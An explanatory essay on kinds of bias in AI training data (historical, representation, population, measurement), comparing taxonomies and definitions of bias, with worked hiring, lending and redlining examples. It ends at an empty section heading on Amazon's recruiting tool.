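# Bias in AI training data: historical, representation, population and measurement bias, and when they amount to injustice

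## How data becomes a decision, and where four kinds of bias enter

Training data is biased when it leads an AI system to treat some people wrongly. Most AI systems today use machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from recorded examples, called training data. Older software followed a rule that a programmer wrote. Banks use machine learning systems to judge loan applications, employers use them to sort CVs, and American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again.

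Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that "the data was biased", the usual explanation when such a system does harm, covers too many different faults to help anyone repair one. The records may accurately describe an unjust world (historical bias), include too few people from some group (representation bias), come from a different mix of people than the system will judge (population bias), or measure the wrong thing (measurement bias). A system with any of these faults can still pass its builders' accuracy tests, which is one reason writers still argue over what "bias" should cover.

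### From the world to a decision

Suppose an employer receives ten thousand job applications a year but has only enough recruiters to read a thousand of them. It wants a program to choose which thousand they read.

The first step is to choose whose records the model will learn from. The people about whom the system will make decisions are its target population, here everyone who will apply from next year on. Nobody can record them yet, so the employer takes a sample of people it already knows about, most likely its own past applicants. It knows how well the people it hired performed, but not how well those it rejected would have, so a model of job performance learns only from people who passed the old selection. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021, the revised version of their paper) describes the same step for a loan system. The team might sample residents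 of one state, past loan applicants, or people with credit cards. The people who apply after launch may not resemble any of these samples.

The next step is to choose features and labels. A feature is a recorded fact about a case that the model uses as input, such as years of experience or a degree. A label is the recorded answer for the case, which the model learns to predict. The employer wants to know whether a person would do the job well, but personnel files don't record that directly. So it uses a proxy, which is something recorded that stands in for what one wants to know, such as a manager's rating or a promotion within two years.

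Features are often proxies too. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) describe a hiring model that uses time in the previous job, productivity and lost hours as proxies for "employment suitability". The same model might use distance from the workplace, because long commutes are correlated with quitting, and would then give lower scores to candidates from certain neighbourhoods. Deleting race or sex from the data does not prevent this, because a model can infer race from a zip code or gender from a browsing history.

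Fitting the model, or training it, means searching through a family of possible rules for the one whose predictions come closest to the labels on average. Write x for a person's features, y for the label and f for the rule. A loss function J gives the penalty when f(x) misses y. Training then looks for the f that makes

E[J(f(x), y)]

as small as possible, where E is the average over the training records. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, give the most common choice of penalty, the squared difference (f(x) − y)².

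The average error is calculated over the people in the files, who may not resemble next year's applicants. Each group also counts toward the average in proportion to its share of the records. Suppose 95 of every 100 records describe men. One rule is wrong about 10% of the men and 40% of the women, and another is wrong about 12% of the men and 10% of the women. Their average errors are 11.5% and 11.9%, so training selects the first rule, even if nobody in the company wanted a rule that works so much worse for women.

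The fitted model usually produces a score, which someone has to turn into a yes or a no. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann's 2025 doctoral thesis at the University of Zurich, describes the simplest rule, a single threshold τ. The decision is 1 (invite) if the predicted score is above τ and 0 (reject) otherwise. A false positive invites someone who would not have done the job well, and a false negative rejects someone who would have. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and the two errors affect different people. Suresh and Guttag point out that in the loan example, applicants worry about false negatives and lenders about false positives. In a criminal court these concerns are reversed, because a "positive" there is a prediction of reoffending, and a false positive can keep a person in jail.

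Thresholds can also work against groups with few records. Hellström and colleagues describe a loan system that rejects an application even though the model classes it as "approve", because the probability the model assigns to that answer is below the required level. Less data normally means more uncertainty, so people from these groups fall below the threshold more often.

Builders count errors against the recorded label because it is the only answer they have. If managers' ratings understate the quality of women's work, the screener's rejection of a capable woman can appear in the test results as correct.

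Finally somebody acts on the output. A recruiter reads the shortlist, and the rest of the applicants get a form letter. That is a harm of allocation, in a distinction Suresh and Guttag take from Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach: the system withholds an opportunity or a resource. A harm of representation occurs when a system stigmatises or stereotypes a group, whether or not anyone loses a job or a loan by it. Their example is a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records when a user types in African American names. If a lender sees the advertisement and turns the applicant down, the harm is one of allocation. If no lender ever looks, the search engine has still spread the stereotype. (Harms of representation have no special tie to representation bias. The similar names are an accident of the literature.)

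### Where each bias enters

Historical bias starts in the world, before anyone records data. Data carries this bias when it accurately records a world that injustice shaped or that conflicts with the values the system should serve. If the employer kept women out of engineering posts for thirty years, an accurate record of its successful engineers will show mostly men. The test is whether the recorded world was itself unjust, which statistics alone cannot determine. Suresh and Guttag call historical bias a normative concern that remains even with perfect sampling and measurement.

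Representation bias means that the data contain too few examples of some group for the model to learn that group well. It enters when people choose whom to record, and even a sample that accurately reflects the population can have it. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset that covers adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. Even if the sample matches that population exactly, the model will probably be less reliable for pregnant patients because it has fewer examples of them to learn from.

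Population bias is a different fault that enters at the same step. It is a systematic difference between the make-up of the people in the data and that of the target population. Data that represents Boston well may not represent Indianapolis, and Boston data from thirty years ago will not match Boston now. A large enough Boston dataset could include thousands of examples of every group and still have the wrong mix for Indianapolis, whereas the sample with the pregnant patients has the right mix but too few cases.

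Measurement bias enters when the chosen features and labels capture the intended quantity poorly, or less well for some groups than for others. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factory workers at several sites, where the number of observed errors is used to measure the quality of the work. If supervisors watch one site more closely, they will see more errors there, and its workers will look worse than equally careful colleagues elsewhere.

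### Why the diagnosis decides the remedy

Suresh and Guttag open their 2019 paper with two invented engineers. One is building a system that detects smiles in photographs, and she notices that it misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more images of women until she has as many as she has of men, retrains the model, and its performance on women improves. Her colleague is building a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, using a dataset of candidates and the ratings people gave them. His model rates women as suitable far less often than men. Encouraged by her success, he collects many more records of women, but the model's behaviour does not change.

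The smile detector had representation bias. Its labels were sound, because smiles are as easy to label correctly on women's faces as on men's, and its only problem was that it had too few examples of women. The candidate model had measurement bias. The engineer wanted to predict how qualified candidates were but had recorded other people's opinions of their qualifications, which were lower for women.

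More records could not correct the raters' prejudice. Suppose each rating equals the person's true suitability plus random error, and that raters also take half a point off for women. Random error shrinks with averaging: if it is typically one point, the average over 100 women is uncertain by about 0.1 of a point, and the average over 10,000 women by about 0.01. The half-point deduction is the same in both averages, so a model trained on more records only learns the prejudice more precisely.

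The example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often either fault occurs in practice, but its logic is sound and the paper sets it out formally. Suresh and Guttag treat making a dataset as a chain of operations. A sampling function s draws some people from the whole population. Two further functions, r and t, turn what is true of those people into recorded features and recorded labels, and the model learns from these records. Collecting more data changes s but not r or t, so it cannot fix a fault in either of them. Likewise, choosing a better label does not help a group that the sample hardly contains. Anyone who repairs only s is assuming, usually without saying so, that r and t are acceptable, which happened to be true in the smile engineer's case.

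For historical bias the advice has shifted. The 2019 paper lumps it with measurement bias as a problem in how features and labels come about, and expects extra data to do little for either. In the 2021 revision, Suresh and Guttag place historical bias in the population itself, and this opens a way to use sampling after all. A team can deliberately over-sample or under-sample so that the training data no longer shows the pattern it objects to. That is a very different act from the smile engineer's. She was trying to cover the world better, whereas this team would be departing from the world on purpose, and would have to say what it thinks the world should look like. (The revision also replaces the smile detector with a model that misses heart attacks in women. The lesson is the same.)

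How much a diagnosis helps in choosing a remedy is debatable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists remedies for each kind of bias. For historical bias, it suggests reweighting records, constraining the outputs and having trained people review them; for representation bias, it suggests collecting set numbers of records from each group and reporting results by group. Suresh and Guttag refuse to draw up such a list because they do not want to imply that general solutions exist. Their caution seems right for the details, since a fix for a hiring model may be useless in a clinic. But the list is useful for ruling out wrong remedies, which would have saved the second engineer his trouble. Sometimes the diagnosis will show that no available remedy would fix the problem, and then it may be sensible not to deploy the system.

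### How the main taxonomies divide the ground

The 2019 framework lists six sources of harm. Historical, representation and measurement bias arise as the data is produced. The other three, aggregation, evaluation and deployment bias, arise after data collection, and good data does not prevent them.

Aggregation bias occurs when one model serves groups for whom the same input means different things. HbA1c, a blood marker used to monitor diabetes, differs in complex ways between ethnic groups and sexes, so a single model of diabetic complications may suit no group well even if all appear in equal numbers. Evaluation bias occurs when the builders test a model on the wrong people or with the wrong measure of performance. Dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common benchmarks (shared test sets) for face analysis, so a product could do badly on them with little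 effect on its score. Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and how people use it, as when a court uses a tool designed to predict reoffending to help set the length of a sentence. The 2021 revision adds a seventh source, learning bias, in which choices about the model itself widen the gaps between groups. Shrinking a model to save space, for example, tends to preserve information about common cases at the expense of rare ones.

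*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) lists nineteen types of bias and arranges them around a loop in which data shapes the algorithm, the algorithm's output affects what users do, and what users do becomes new data. In a search engine, for example, people click mostly on the top results, the engine records the clicks, and the top results stay on top. The survey places measurement and representation bias at the step from data to algorithm, and historical and population bias at the step from users to data. Some of the nineteen types overlap, so there are fewer than nineteen separate faults. The survey calls sampling bias "similar to representation bias" and makes self-selection bias a subtype of sampling bias. It describes the definitions as intertwined, and Mehrabi and colleagues placed each type where they thought it had the most effect.

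The NIST scheme, by Schwartz and colleagues, classifies bias by who or what produces it. Systemic bias comes from the procedures of institutions that favor some groups, with or without conscious prejudice. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples and from errors in processing data. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts of the people who build and use the system. The scheme supports the complaint that efforts to deal with AI bias concentrate on datasets and algorithms and overlook institutions and people. Historical bias belongs in the systemic category, and population, representation and measurement bias belong in the statistical one. Measurement bias fits there only loosely, since a perfectly representative sample can have distorted labels.

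| Bias | Suresh and Guttag | Mehrabi and colleagues | Schwartz and colleagues | Hellström and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Own category | Users to data | Systemic | A biased world |
| Representation | Own category | Data to algorithm | Statistical | Data generation, as sampling bias |
| Population | Part of representation bias | Users to data | Statistical | Data generation, as sampling bias |
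| Measurement | Own category | Data to algorithm | Statistical | Data generation, split into specification, measurement and annotator bias |

The row for population bias shows the least agreement. Suresh and Guttag put the Boston and Indianapolis problem under representation bias. Olteanu and colleagues list population bias separately in their catalogue of faults in social data. Mehrabi and colleagues follow them on this point, and the NIST glossary also lists it separately. Hellström and colleagues treat "population bias" as another name for sampling bias. Sources can also use the same label with different meanings. NIST's glossary defines representation bias as non-random sampling of subgroups, so that trends in one population fail to carry over to another. Mehrabi and colleagues define sampling bias in almost the same way.

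Sources also disagree about how to classify bias in human judgements used as labels. For Suresh and Guttag, the candidate ratings are a case of measurement bias. Hellström and colleagues would classify the bias by where the judgements came from. Prejudice from people hired to label the data is annotator bias, but if the labels are real past decisions copied from an organization's files, the bias is historical. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise classifies Amazon's recruiting tool, which penalised women, as a case of historical bias, on the grounds that its data accurately recorded an unjust world.

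Both readings can be correct, depending on what the employer wants the label to stand for. The old decisions accurately record whom managers used to hire, with the injustice lying in that history, but they are a bad measure of who would have done the job well. An employer can't diagnose its own system until it has decided which of these it is trying to predict.

These three schemes remain the common reference points. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, analysed the abstracts of 6,520 papers and treated them as the field's standard typologies. In October 2025, Google Scholar showed 7,820 citations for the survey by Mehrabi and colleagues, 875 for Suresh and Guttag, and 627 for the NIST document. Jarrahi and colleagues also found the standard types too narrow in places, for instance on institutional accountability.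 Their comparison leaves NIST out of the row for measurement bias, although the NIST glossary defines the term. Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval*, adopt the loop of Mehrabi and colleagues for photographic archives, but note that it offers little on missing catalogue data or on descriptions that rest on a colonial-era archivist's assumptions.

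The categories are not mutually exclusive in any of the schemes, and one variable can carry two biases at once. Developers of crime-prediction tools often use arrests as a proxy for crime. This introduces measurement bias because police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to arrest more often there. Suresh and Guttag observe that even a perfect measure of crime might still reflect the historical conditions that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods. Better measurement would therefore remove the measurement bias but not the historical bias, and collecting more arrest records would remove neither. The reason to distinguish the four biases, even when they occur together, is that they need different remedies.

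## Why "consistently flawed output" is too narrow a definition

Many people who build or study AI systems use "bias" to mean only output that is consistently wrong in the same direction. This definition covers a model that keeps overestimating crime in one neighbourhood, but excludes a model whose predictions come true, even if it is objectionable in other ways. The definition comes from statistics and has advantages over vaguer uses of the word.

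### The narrow view at its strongest

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the gap between its average value and the true value of the thing it estimates:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

Here E is the average over all the samples the team might have drawn. A bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too heavy every time has a bias of +2 kg. A scale that alternates between 2 kg too heavy and 2 kg too light has no bias, even though every reading is wrong, because its errors average to zero. A team testing a model usually has one model and many people, so it uses a similar measure, the average of prediction minus recorded outcome across everyone in the test.

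The definition singles out steady errors, like the half-point that the prejudiced raters took off for women. Emory and Grossman (2026) point out in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* that random errors in a large dataset tend to cancel out.

The formula also produces a number that an auditor can check, track from year to year and set a limit on. Two people who disagree about affirmative action can compute it from the same records and get the same answer. In *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, Edenberg and Wood (2023) describe the formula as one of the most frequently used technical definitions of fairness, though they think it is a poor one.

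Statisticians do not treat every such bias as a fault. An estimate's expected squared error equals its bias squared plus its variance, which measures scatter, so a little bias can be worth accepting if it greatly reduces the variance. Suppose an employer has only a handful of records from which to estimate how well a small college's graduates perform. The average of those records has no bias but a variance of 25, so its expected squared error is 25. The employer could instead move the estimate halfway towards the average for all colleges, which it knows well. If the small college is really 4 points better than that average, the new estimate has a bias of −2, but its variance falls to a quarter, 6.25, so its expected squared error is 4 + 6.25 = 10.25. The biased estimate is more accurate, but it gives graduates of an unusually good small college less credit than they have earned, which may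 be unfair to them.

### The bias that no model can do without

In machine learning, "bias" can also mean inductive bias, the assumptions a program uses to get from its examples to cases it has not seen. Suppose three employees with 1, 2 and 3 years of experience received ratings of 1, 2 and 3. The rule f(x) = x fits these ratings perfectly and predicts a 4 for an employee with 4 years. The rule f(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits them perfectly but predicts a 10. The data give no reason to prefer either rule. Most people would choose the straight line because it is simpler, and a preference for simple rules is an inductive bias.

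The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a program needs some bias to learn from examples. Many generalisations will always fit the training examples, and a program without a basis for choosing among them could only repeat the examples back. That basis might be knowledge of the subject or a preference for simpler rules. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) retells this argument and cautions that it does not show that more bias is better or that any particular bias helps, since at least one of the rules that fit the examples will get every new case wrong. People who cite Mitchell often omit this caution.

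Inductive bias need not involve prejudice or even error. Emory and Grossman describe a similar "positive-tendency" bias. Their example is autocorrect, which leans towards "the" over "teh", as its users want. Someone who says that all AI is biased and always will be is right about inductive bias, but hasn't answered a person who says that a hiring program is biased against women.

### Three cases that test the narrow view

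Suppose the employer's screening program scores every applicant 5 points too low, so applicants who deserve 82, 74 and 61 get 77, 69 and 56. The statistical bias is −5. But recruiters read only the thousand highest-scoring applications, and because every score is lowered by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and they read the same thousand they would have read without the bias.

The error is harmless here because of how the employer uses the scores. If the employer invited everyone above a fixed mark of 70, applicants whose true scores lay between 70 and 75 would miss out, including the one who deserved 74. That would be a loss, though it would not obviously favour one group over another. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, distinguish comparative harms, where an algorithm unjustly favours one group, from non-comparative harms, where it makes everyone worse off.

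In a hypothetical court, a model gives each defendant a risk score from 0 to 100. It overstates the risk by 10 points for everyone in one group and understates it by 10 points for everyone in another group of the same size, so the average error is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. If the court detains everyone who scores above 50, it jails a defendant from the first group whose true risk is 45 and releases one from the second group whose true risk is 55.

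A defender of the narrow view can rightly reply that any competent audit would calculate the average error for each group separately, which gives +10 and −10 and exposes the fault. But the auditor must first decide which groups to compare. Defendants differ in race, sex, age, handedness and the first letter of their surnames, and ten yes-or-no attributes already make 1,024 combinations, some of which will show errors that lean one way by chance. An auditor who checks race and ignores handedness is relying on a view, surely a correct one, about which differences in treatment would be wrong, and that view does not come from the formula.

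The last case is harder for the narrow view. A firm has never promoted a mother who works part-time. A model trained on the firm's records predicts that no such employee will be promoted, and it is right every time. Suppose it is also right about everyone else, so that its error is zero on average, in every group and for every employee. If the firm uses the predictions to decide who gets management training, mothers who work part-time will get none, however able they are.

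Emory and Grossman hold that "all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias". The promotion model is a counterexample if it is judged by how well it predicts promotion. They could reply that it should instead predict how well each employee would manage, and that by that measure its predictions for these mothers are far too low. This reasonable reply amounts to a diagnosis of measurement bias. But nothing in the records shows that promotion is the wrong target. Anyone who calls it the wrong target already believes that who gets trained should depend on ability and not on part-time motherhood.

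Sometimes there is no better target to switch to. Fazelpour and Danks imagine a university where systemic racism makes minority students less likely to succeed, so a model trained on its records gives those students a lower probability of success. The university did want to predict success, and the model may predict it well. One could redefine the target again, as success at a university without racism, but then the "true value" in the formula is whatever a just world would have produced, which makes the narrow definition a moral one.

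So consistent error is neither sufficient nor necessary for unjust bias. The uniform 5-point error deprives nobody of a place, and the promotion model is unjustly biased even though it makes no errors. Emory and Grossman give a similar example. A gambler secretly plays with a die weighted to land on six, while a class of students openly builds an identical die because their teacher has promised better grades for sixes. The dice are equally biased, but only the gambler cheats anyone.

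The claim that the formula is neutral between political views is also too strong. Phillips-Brown (2024), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, calls a system neutral only if no values apart from its own aim affect how it works, and argues that search engines cannot meet this condition. They aim at relevance, which has several dimensions. For the query "hurricane", one page explains in depth how hurricanes form but covers an obscure storm, while another explains little but covers Hurricane Katrina. The idea of relevance does not settle how much popularity should count against depth, so some other value has to. Some philosophers dispute that relevance leaves this weighting open. Still, job performance looks at least as mixed as relevance, since it includes speed, care and help given to colleagues. Somebody has to weigh these before the formula has a "true value" to work with. After that, the arithmetic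 is neutral, and two auditors will agree on it.

### Systematic and unfair

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, offers the most direct correction to the narrow definition. It uses "bias" as a moral criticism only for systems that discriminate both systematically and unfairly. The first condition excludes random glitches that could affect anyone. The second excludes the uniform 5-point error but includes the promotion model, because a system can deny people an opportunity on unreasonable grounds without making any false predictions.

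*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes a case that meets both conditions. School boards in the Toronto area used alphabetical order to assign online pupils to virtual classrooms, then fell behind in hiring teachers for them. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start. Alphabetical order contains no error, and nobody chose it out of prejudice, but surnames are distributed unevenly across racial groups. Stinson calculates from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander Americans have a last name starting with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white Americans. Stinson also once supervised an exam in a hall that held about 80 students with Z surnames, all but one of them Asian. Alphabetical order had sorted these students by race just as systematically, but it did them no harm because they had the same desks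 and lighting as everyone else.

Friedman and Nissenbaum also divided bias by where it comes from. Preexisting bias is already present in society or in the designers, who may not be aware of it. Technical bias comes from the limits of hardware or software, as when a screen is too small to show every option or a program reduces an ambiguous idea to a crude formula. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, for example when a designer supplies written instructions but the users cannot read.

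These origins can be hard to tell apart. Stinson's test case is Street Bump, a phone app that detected potholes during car journeys and reported them so that a city could direct its repair crews. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they sent in more reports. All three labels fit, because the inequality existed beforehand, the fault depended on the technology, and it arose because the app's users were not the ones its designers expected. The app can be judged unfair to poorer neighbourhoods without choosing between the labels, but the choice might affect how to fix it.

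### Departures from a standard, and broken symmetry

Friedman and Nissenbaum included a moral judgement in their definition of bias. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, instead define bias as departure from a standard, which may be statistical, legal, moral or of some other kind. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may match that city's driving habits exactly and still be biased when judged as a car for the whole United States.

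Danks and London's definition makes people say which standard they mean. When they wrote, women held 7.8% of jobs in aerospace engineering and 97% in speech and language pathology. Both professions depart from the make-up of the population, but whether either departs from a moral standard depends on why the imbalance exists. The aerospace figure is more suspicious, because workplaces have a history of discriminating against women and not against men. Danks and London conclude that calling something biased is uninformative unless the speaker also says which standard it departs from, by how much, and whether anyone should object.

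Danks and London also point out that standards can conflict. Some facts about a person carry statistical information that a decision-maker ought not to use. A program must either break the moral or legal standard by using such a fact or depart from the statistical standard by ignoring it. They say it is then no longer clear what "unbiased" would mean. Builders who resample their data to remove an unjust pattern accept a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

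The definition covers too much. Waters and Honenberger object that every crime departs from a legal standard, and an athlete who fails a tryout departs from a standard of performance, though nobody would call either one a bias. They take their own definition from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) starts from the idea of bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Kishore (2024), in a review of the book, gives the example of an Uber driver who accepts every booking except those from Black women. Kelly also allows for bias without blame, as when a biased coin departs from the standard of a fair one.

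Consistent departure is still not enough for bias. A review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a basketball referee who always penalises the attacker for a collision that is really the defender's fault, and does this equally often to both teams. His calls are consistently wrong, but he is incompetent rather than biased. Kelly replies to such objections that he wants to capture the theoretically important idea, which may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. He also observes that typical biases break a symmetry, meaning a requirement to treat like cases alike, and this gives a better answer. The referee treats both teams alike, and the program that scores everyone 5 points too low treats everyone alike, so neither breaks the symmetry.

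A system can be unjust without being biased in Kelly's sense, because it can treat everyone alike and still treat them badly. The same review cites a footballer's remark that his coach, Vince Lombardi, treated everyone the same, "just like dogs".

Waters and Honenberger define bias as the breaking of a symmetry standard relevant to the context, and accept that many such breaks are harmless. Hospital records that show more prostate cancer in men than in women are asymmetrical but need no correction. They give three reasons why a bias may be unacceptable: it may make the system less accurate about something it is supposed to represent, distribute resources unfairly, or depart from a sound way of reaching decisions. A bias can be unacceptable for more than one of these reasons. If a food charity promises to rank requests by need but puts those from certain districts at the bottom, it both breaks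 its own procedure and treats people unfairly.

The three reasons help an investigator decide where to look, but Waters and Honenberger acknowledge that these reasons cannot settle a case without further ethical argument. They also allow that an unfair inequality may be acceptable, for instance when the system benefits the worst-off too and no fairer system is feasible.

Philosophers disagree about whether "bias" has a sense that implies no fault. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that it does, while Kelly (2025), in *In Defense of Bias*, denies that every use of the word without a value judgement is a misuse. If Berker is right, it is a mistake to call the prostate records biased, but they still need no correction, so the dispute in such cases is only about vocabulary.

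### From neutrality to justice

Edenberg and Wood think that members of the public who call for an end to algorithmic bias usually mean an end to racism, sexism and other old injustices. They warn that if experts redefine bias as any departure from any standard, no system will ever be free of it, and people who resist change can dismiss the public's demand as a request for "round squares". They also criticise reducing fairness to a bias measurement, because it leaves out the injustice that people were complaining about. They want to judge systems by inequality, oppression and imbalances of power. Nissenbaum has moved in a similar direction since 1996, and now calls the effort to "solve" bias a "seductive diversion" from asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

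One objection to defining bias as injustice is that people disagree about justice, so every finding of bias would become a political argument that an auditor can't quantify. Edenberg and Wood accept that the disagreement will continue and that companies may use it as an excuse. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, they reply that people with very different moral views still agree that racial discrimination is wrong, and that a theory of justice that could not explain why would need revision. Critics can use such shared convictions to justify a charge of bias with reasons that other citizens can recognise. Edenberg and Wood also quote the statistician John Tukey, who preferred an approximate answer to the right question over an exact answer to the wrong one.

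The reply works for clear cases, such as a rule against promoting mothers who work part-time, which no reasonable theory of justice would defend. It works less well when people share the same values but weigh them differently, and Fazelpour and Danks explain that algorithms make this problem worse. In ordinary politics, people with different priorities can often support the same policy. A learning algorithm needs one exact goal to optimise, and almost any difference in priorities changes that goal and therefore the model. A university that cares slightly more about retaining students than about remedying past inequality will end up with a different system from one that weighs these aims differently.

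The narrow definition has the same difficulty, because the people who use it also choose a target and a set of groups, often without saying so. The moral definition is also easier to audit than it first appears. Once someone has stated the standard, for example that equally able employees should have equal access to training, an auditor can collect evidence on whether the firm meets it. People can then argue openly about whether the standard is the right one.

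Edenberg and Wood see great value in separating the senses and sources of bias, but they also warn that builders can use these distinctions to deflect responsibility. Their example is the "magic avatars" feature that Prisma Labs added to its photo app Lensa in 2022. It turned users' selfies into digital portraits with Stable Diffusion, an image model trained on billions of captioned pictures from the web. One reporter, an Asian woman, got topless and sexualised portraits, while her male colleagues were shown as astronauts and warriors. Prisma made adult images harder to generate and explained on its website that the model had learned from unfiltered internet content and "reflects the biases humans incorporate into the images they produce".

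That diagnosis was at least partly correct, but it was a poor defence, because Prisma had chosen to build on a model trained in this way, and anyone familiar with the internet could have predicted the result. One company's web page does not show how common such evasions are, and Edenberg and Wood offer no count, but their point about the logic still holds.

Stinson adds what Prisma's explanation leaves out. Where a bias sits in a system and who is responsible for it are independent questions. In June 2020, after an image-sharpening tool turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that such systems "are biased when data is biased". Even where this is true, it doesn't settle whether the people who gathered, chose or sold the data were careless, or whether the data is what should be fixed. In Toronto, fixing the data would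 have meant giving children new surnames. So the risk Edenberg and Wood describe is a reason to ask about responsibility separately, not to stop distinguishing one bias from another.

### Naming the standard, then judging the breach

Waters and Honenberger recommend that anyone who calls a system biased should say which symmetry the system breaks, whether breaking it is desirable in that context, and why. But a 2020 analysis by Blodgett and colleagues, cited by Edenberg and Wood, found that most papers on bias in language technology did not critically examine what "bias" meant.

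The word "bias" is most useful when the writer names the standard that a system breaks and then says whether breaking it is unjust. Naming the standard preserves the strength of the narrow definition, because an auditor can test whether the system meets it. Saying whether the breach is unjust addresses the moral question that the public is asking. The promotion model meets the statistical standard perfectly, but it breaks the standard that equally able employees should have the same chance of training. This is unjust because it denies people an opportunity for a reason unrelated to how well they would do the job.

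The names of the four data biases help only with the first step. Representation bias, for example, may or may not be unjust. If a hospital trains a model on men alone and uses it only to detect prostate cancer, leaving out women wrongs nobody. If it uses a model trained only on men to diagnose heart attacks in everyone, women may die as a result.

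## Historical bias: accurate records of an unjust past

Historical bias is the hardest of the four data biases to find by testing a model, because the records that contain it are accurate. When people who control jobs, homes or schools exclude a group, its members end up owning less or holding fewer senior posts. In accurate records, these facts predict outcomes such as repayment or promotion, and a model trained on those records learns to use them.

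A model's prediction that a loan applicant will default may well be right, but the records don't include the reasons for the applicant's financial position. The model gives the same score to an applicant who gambled away her savings and to one whose grandparents could not get a mortgage because of their race. Anyone who reads the score as a measure of character will misjudge the second applicant.

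### A lender with no errors to correct

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. Sellers and banks once kept the second group from buying homes, so its families had no house to borrow against or leave to their children. Today 700 applicants in the first group have savings, but only 400 in the second do. Savings help people keep up their payments when they lose a job or fall ill, so in both groups 95% of applicants with savings repay, against 75% of those without. The lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 90%.

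| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Have savings, approved | 700 | 400 |
| Approved and repay | 665 | 380 |
| No savings, rejected | 300 | 600 |
| Rejected but would have repaid | 225 | 450 |

A model trained on these records predicts that 95% of savers and 75% of everyone else will repay. These rates are exactly right in both groups, so there is no prediction error to correct. Collecting a hundred times as many records or measuring each applicant's savings more carefully would give the same percentages. Yet the lender turns away twice as many people who would have repaid from the second group as from the first.

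Deleting the column that records each applicant's group changes nothing either, because the model never needed it. Savings already carry much of the same information, since two thirds of the people without savings belong to the second group.

The lender could delete savings as well, but in real files a model could reconstruct much of the deleted information from the neighbourhood, the size of past loans and other features. If the files contained no other features, the model would predict the overall average of 86% for everyone, and the lender would reject all 2,000 applicants. Deleting savings but keeping the group column would be worse. The model would then predict 89% for the first group and 83% for the second, so a lender with a cut-off of 85% would approve everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

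### Redlining and credit scores

American housing provides a similar example. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency, drew maps that graded city neighbourhoods by lending risk and marked the lowest grade in red. "Redlining" came to mean refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, usually Black ones.

Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2017) tested whether the maps had lasting effects by linking them to census records and modern credit files, and comparing people who lived close together on opposite sides of a boundary. HOLC's assessors may have drawn their lines where neighbourhoods already differed, so a gap across a line might have existed without any map. The economists therefore compared the real boundaries with "counterfactual" boundaries weighted to resemble them. Segregation rose on the lower-graded side until about 1970 and then began to fall. Home ownership,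 house values and credit scores declined there over the long run, and the difference persists today.

The published version, *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (2021), adds a second test. HOLC mapped only cities above a certain population, so the economists compared cities on either side of the cut-off and found broadly similar results. The abstract reports effects on home ownership, house values, rents and segregation but not credit scores, so the credit-score link deserves more caution than the others. A later study, *HOLC Maps*, notes that researchers had often used these boundaries without systematically examining how the assessors drew them.

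Today's gap is large, however much of it the maps explain. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an American advocacy group, gives median 2021 credit scores from VantageScore, one of the main scoring companies, in the updated edition of its *Past Imperfect* (2016). The median was 639 for Black consumers, 673 for Latino consumers, 730 for white consumers and 752 for Asian consumers. Economists who linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans also found stark gaps by race. One of them, Nathaniel Hendren, told the Minneapolis Fed that they think the differences have their roots in childhood.

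The industry usually defends credit scores by saying that they contain no information about race. PaymentsJournal's *Race and Credit Scores* quotes a former executive of FICO, the dominant scoring company, who says that neither race nor address enters the score, and the article suggests that the gap comes from society and not from the scoring. That may be correct, but it describes historical bias, and borrowers are still affected. A 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, quoted in Bankrate's *Does race affect credit score?*, found that race-blind automated underwriting systems approved minority applicants less often than white ones. The minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to what they were buying.

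Real credit scoring is less clear-cut than the example, in which the model is exactly right about both groups. A gap between groups' scores does not by itself show whether the scores predict repayment equally well for everyone, so other biases may contribute to the gap along with historical bias.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

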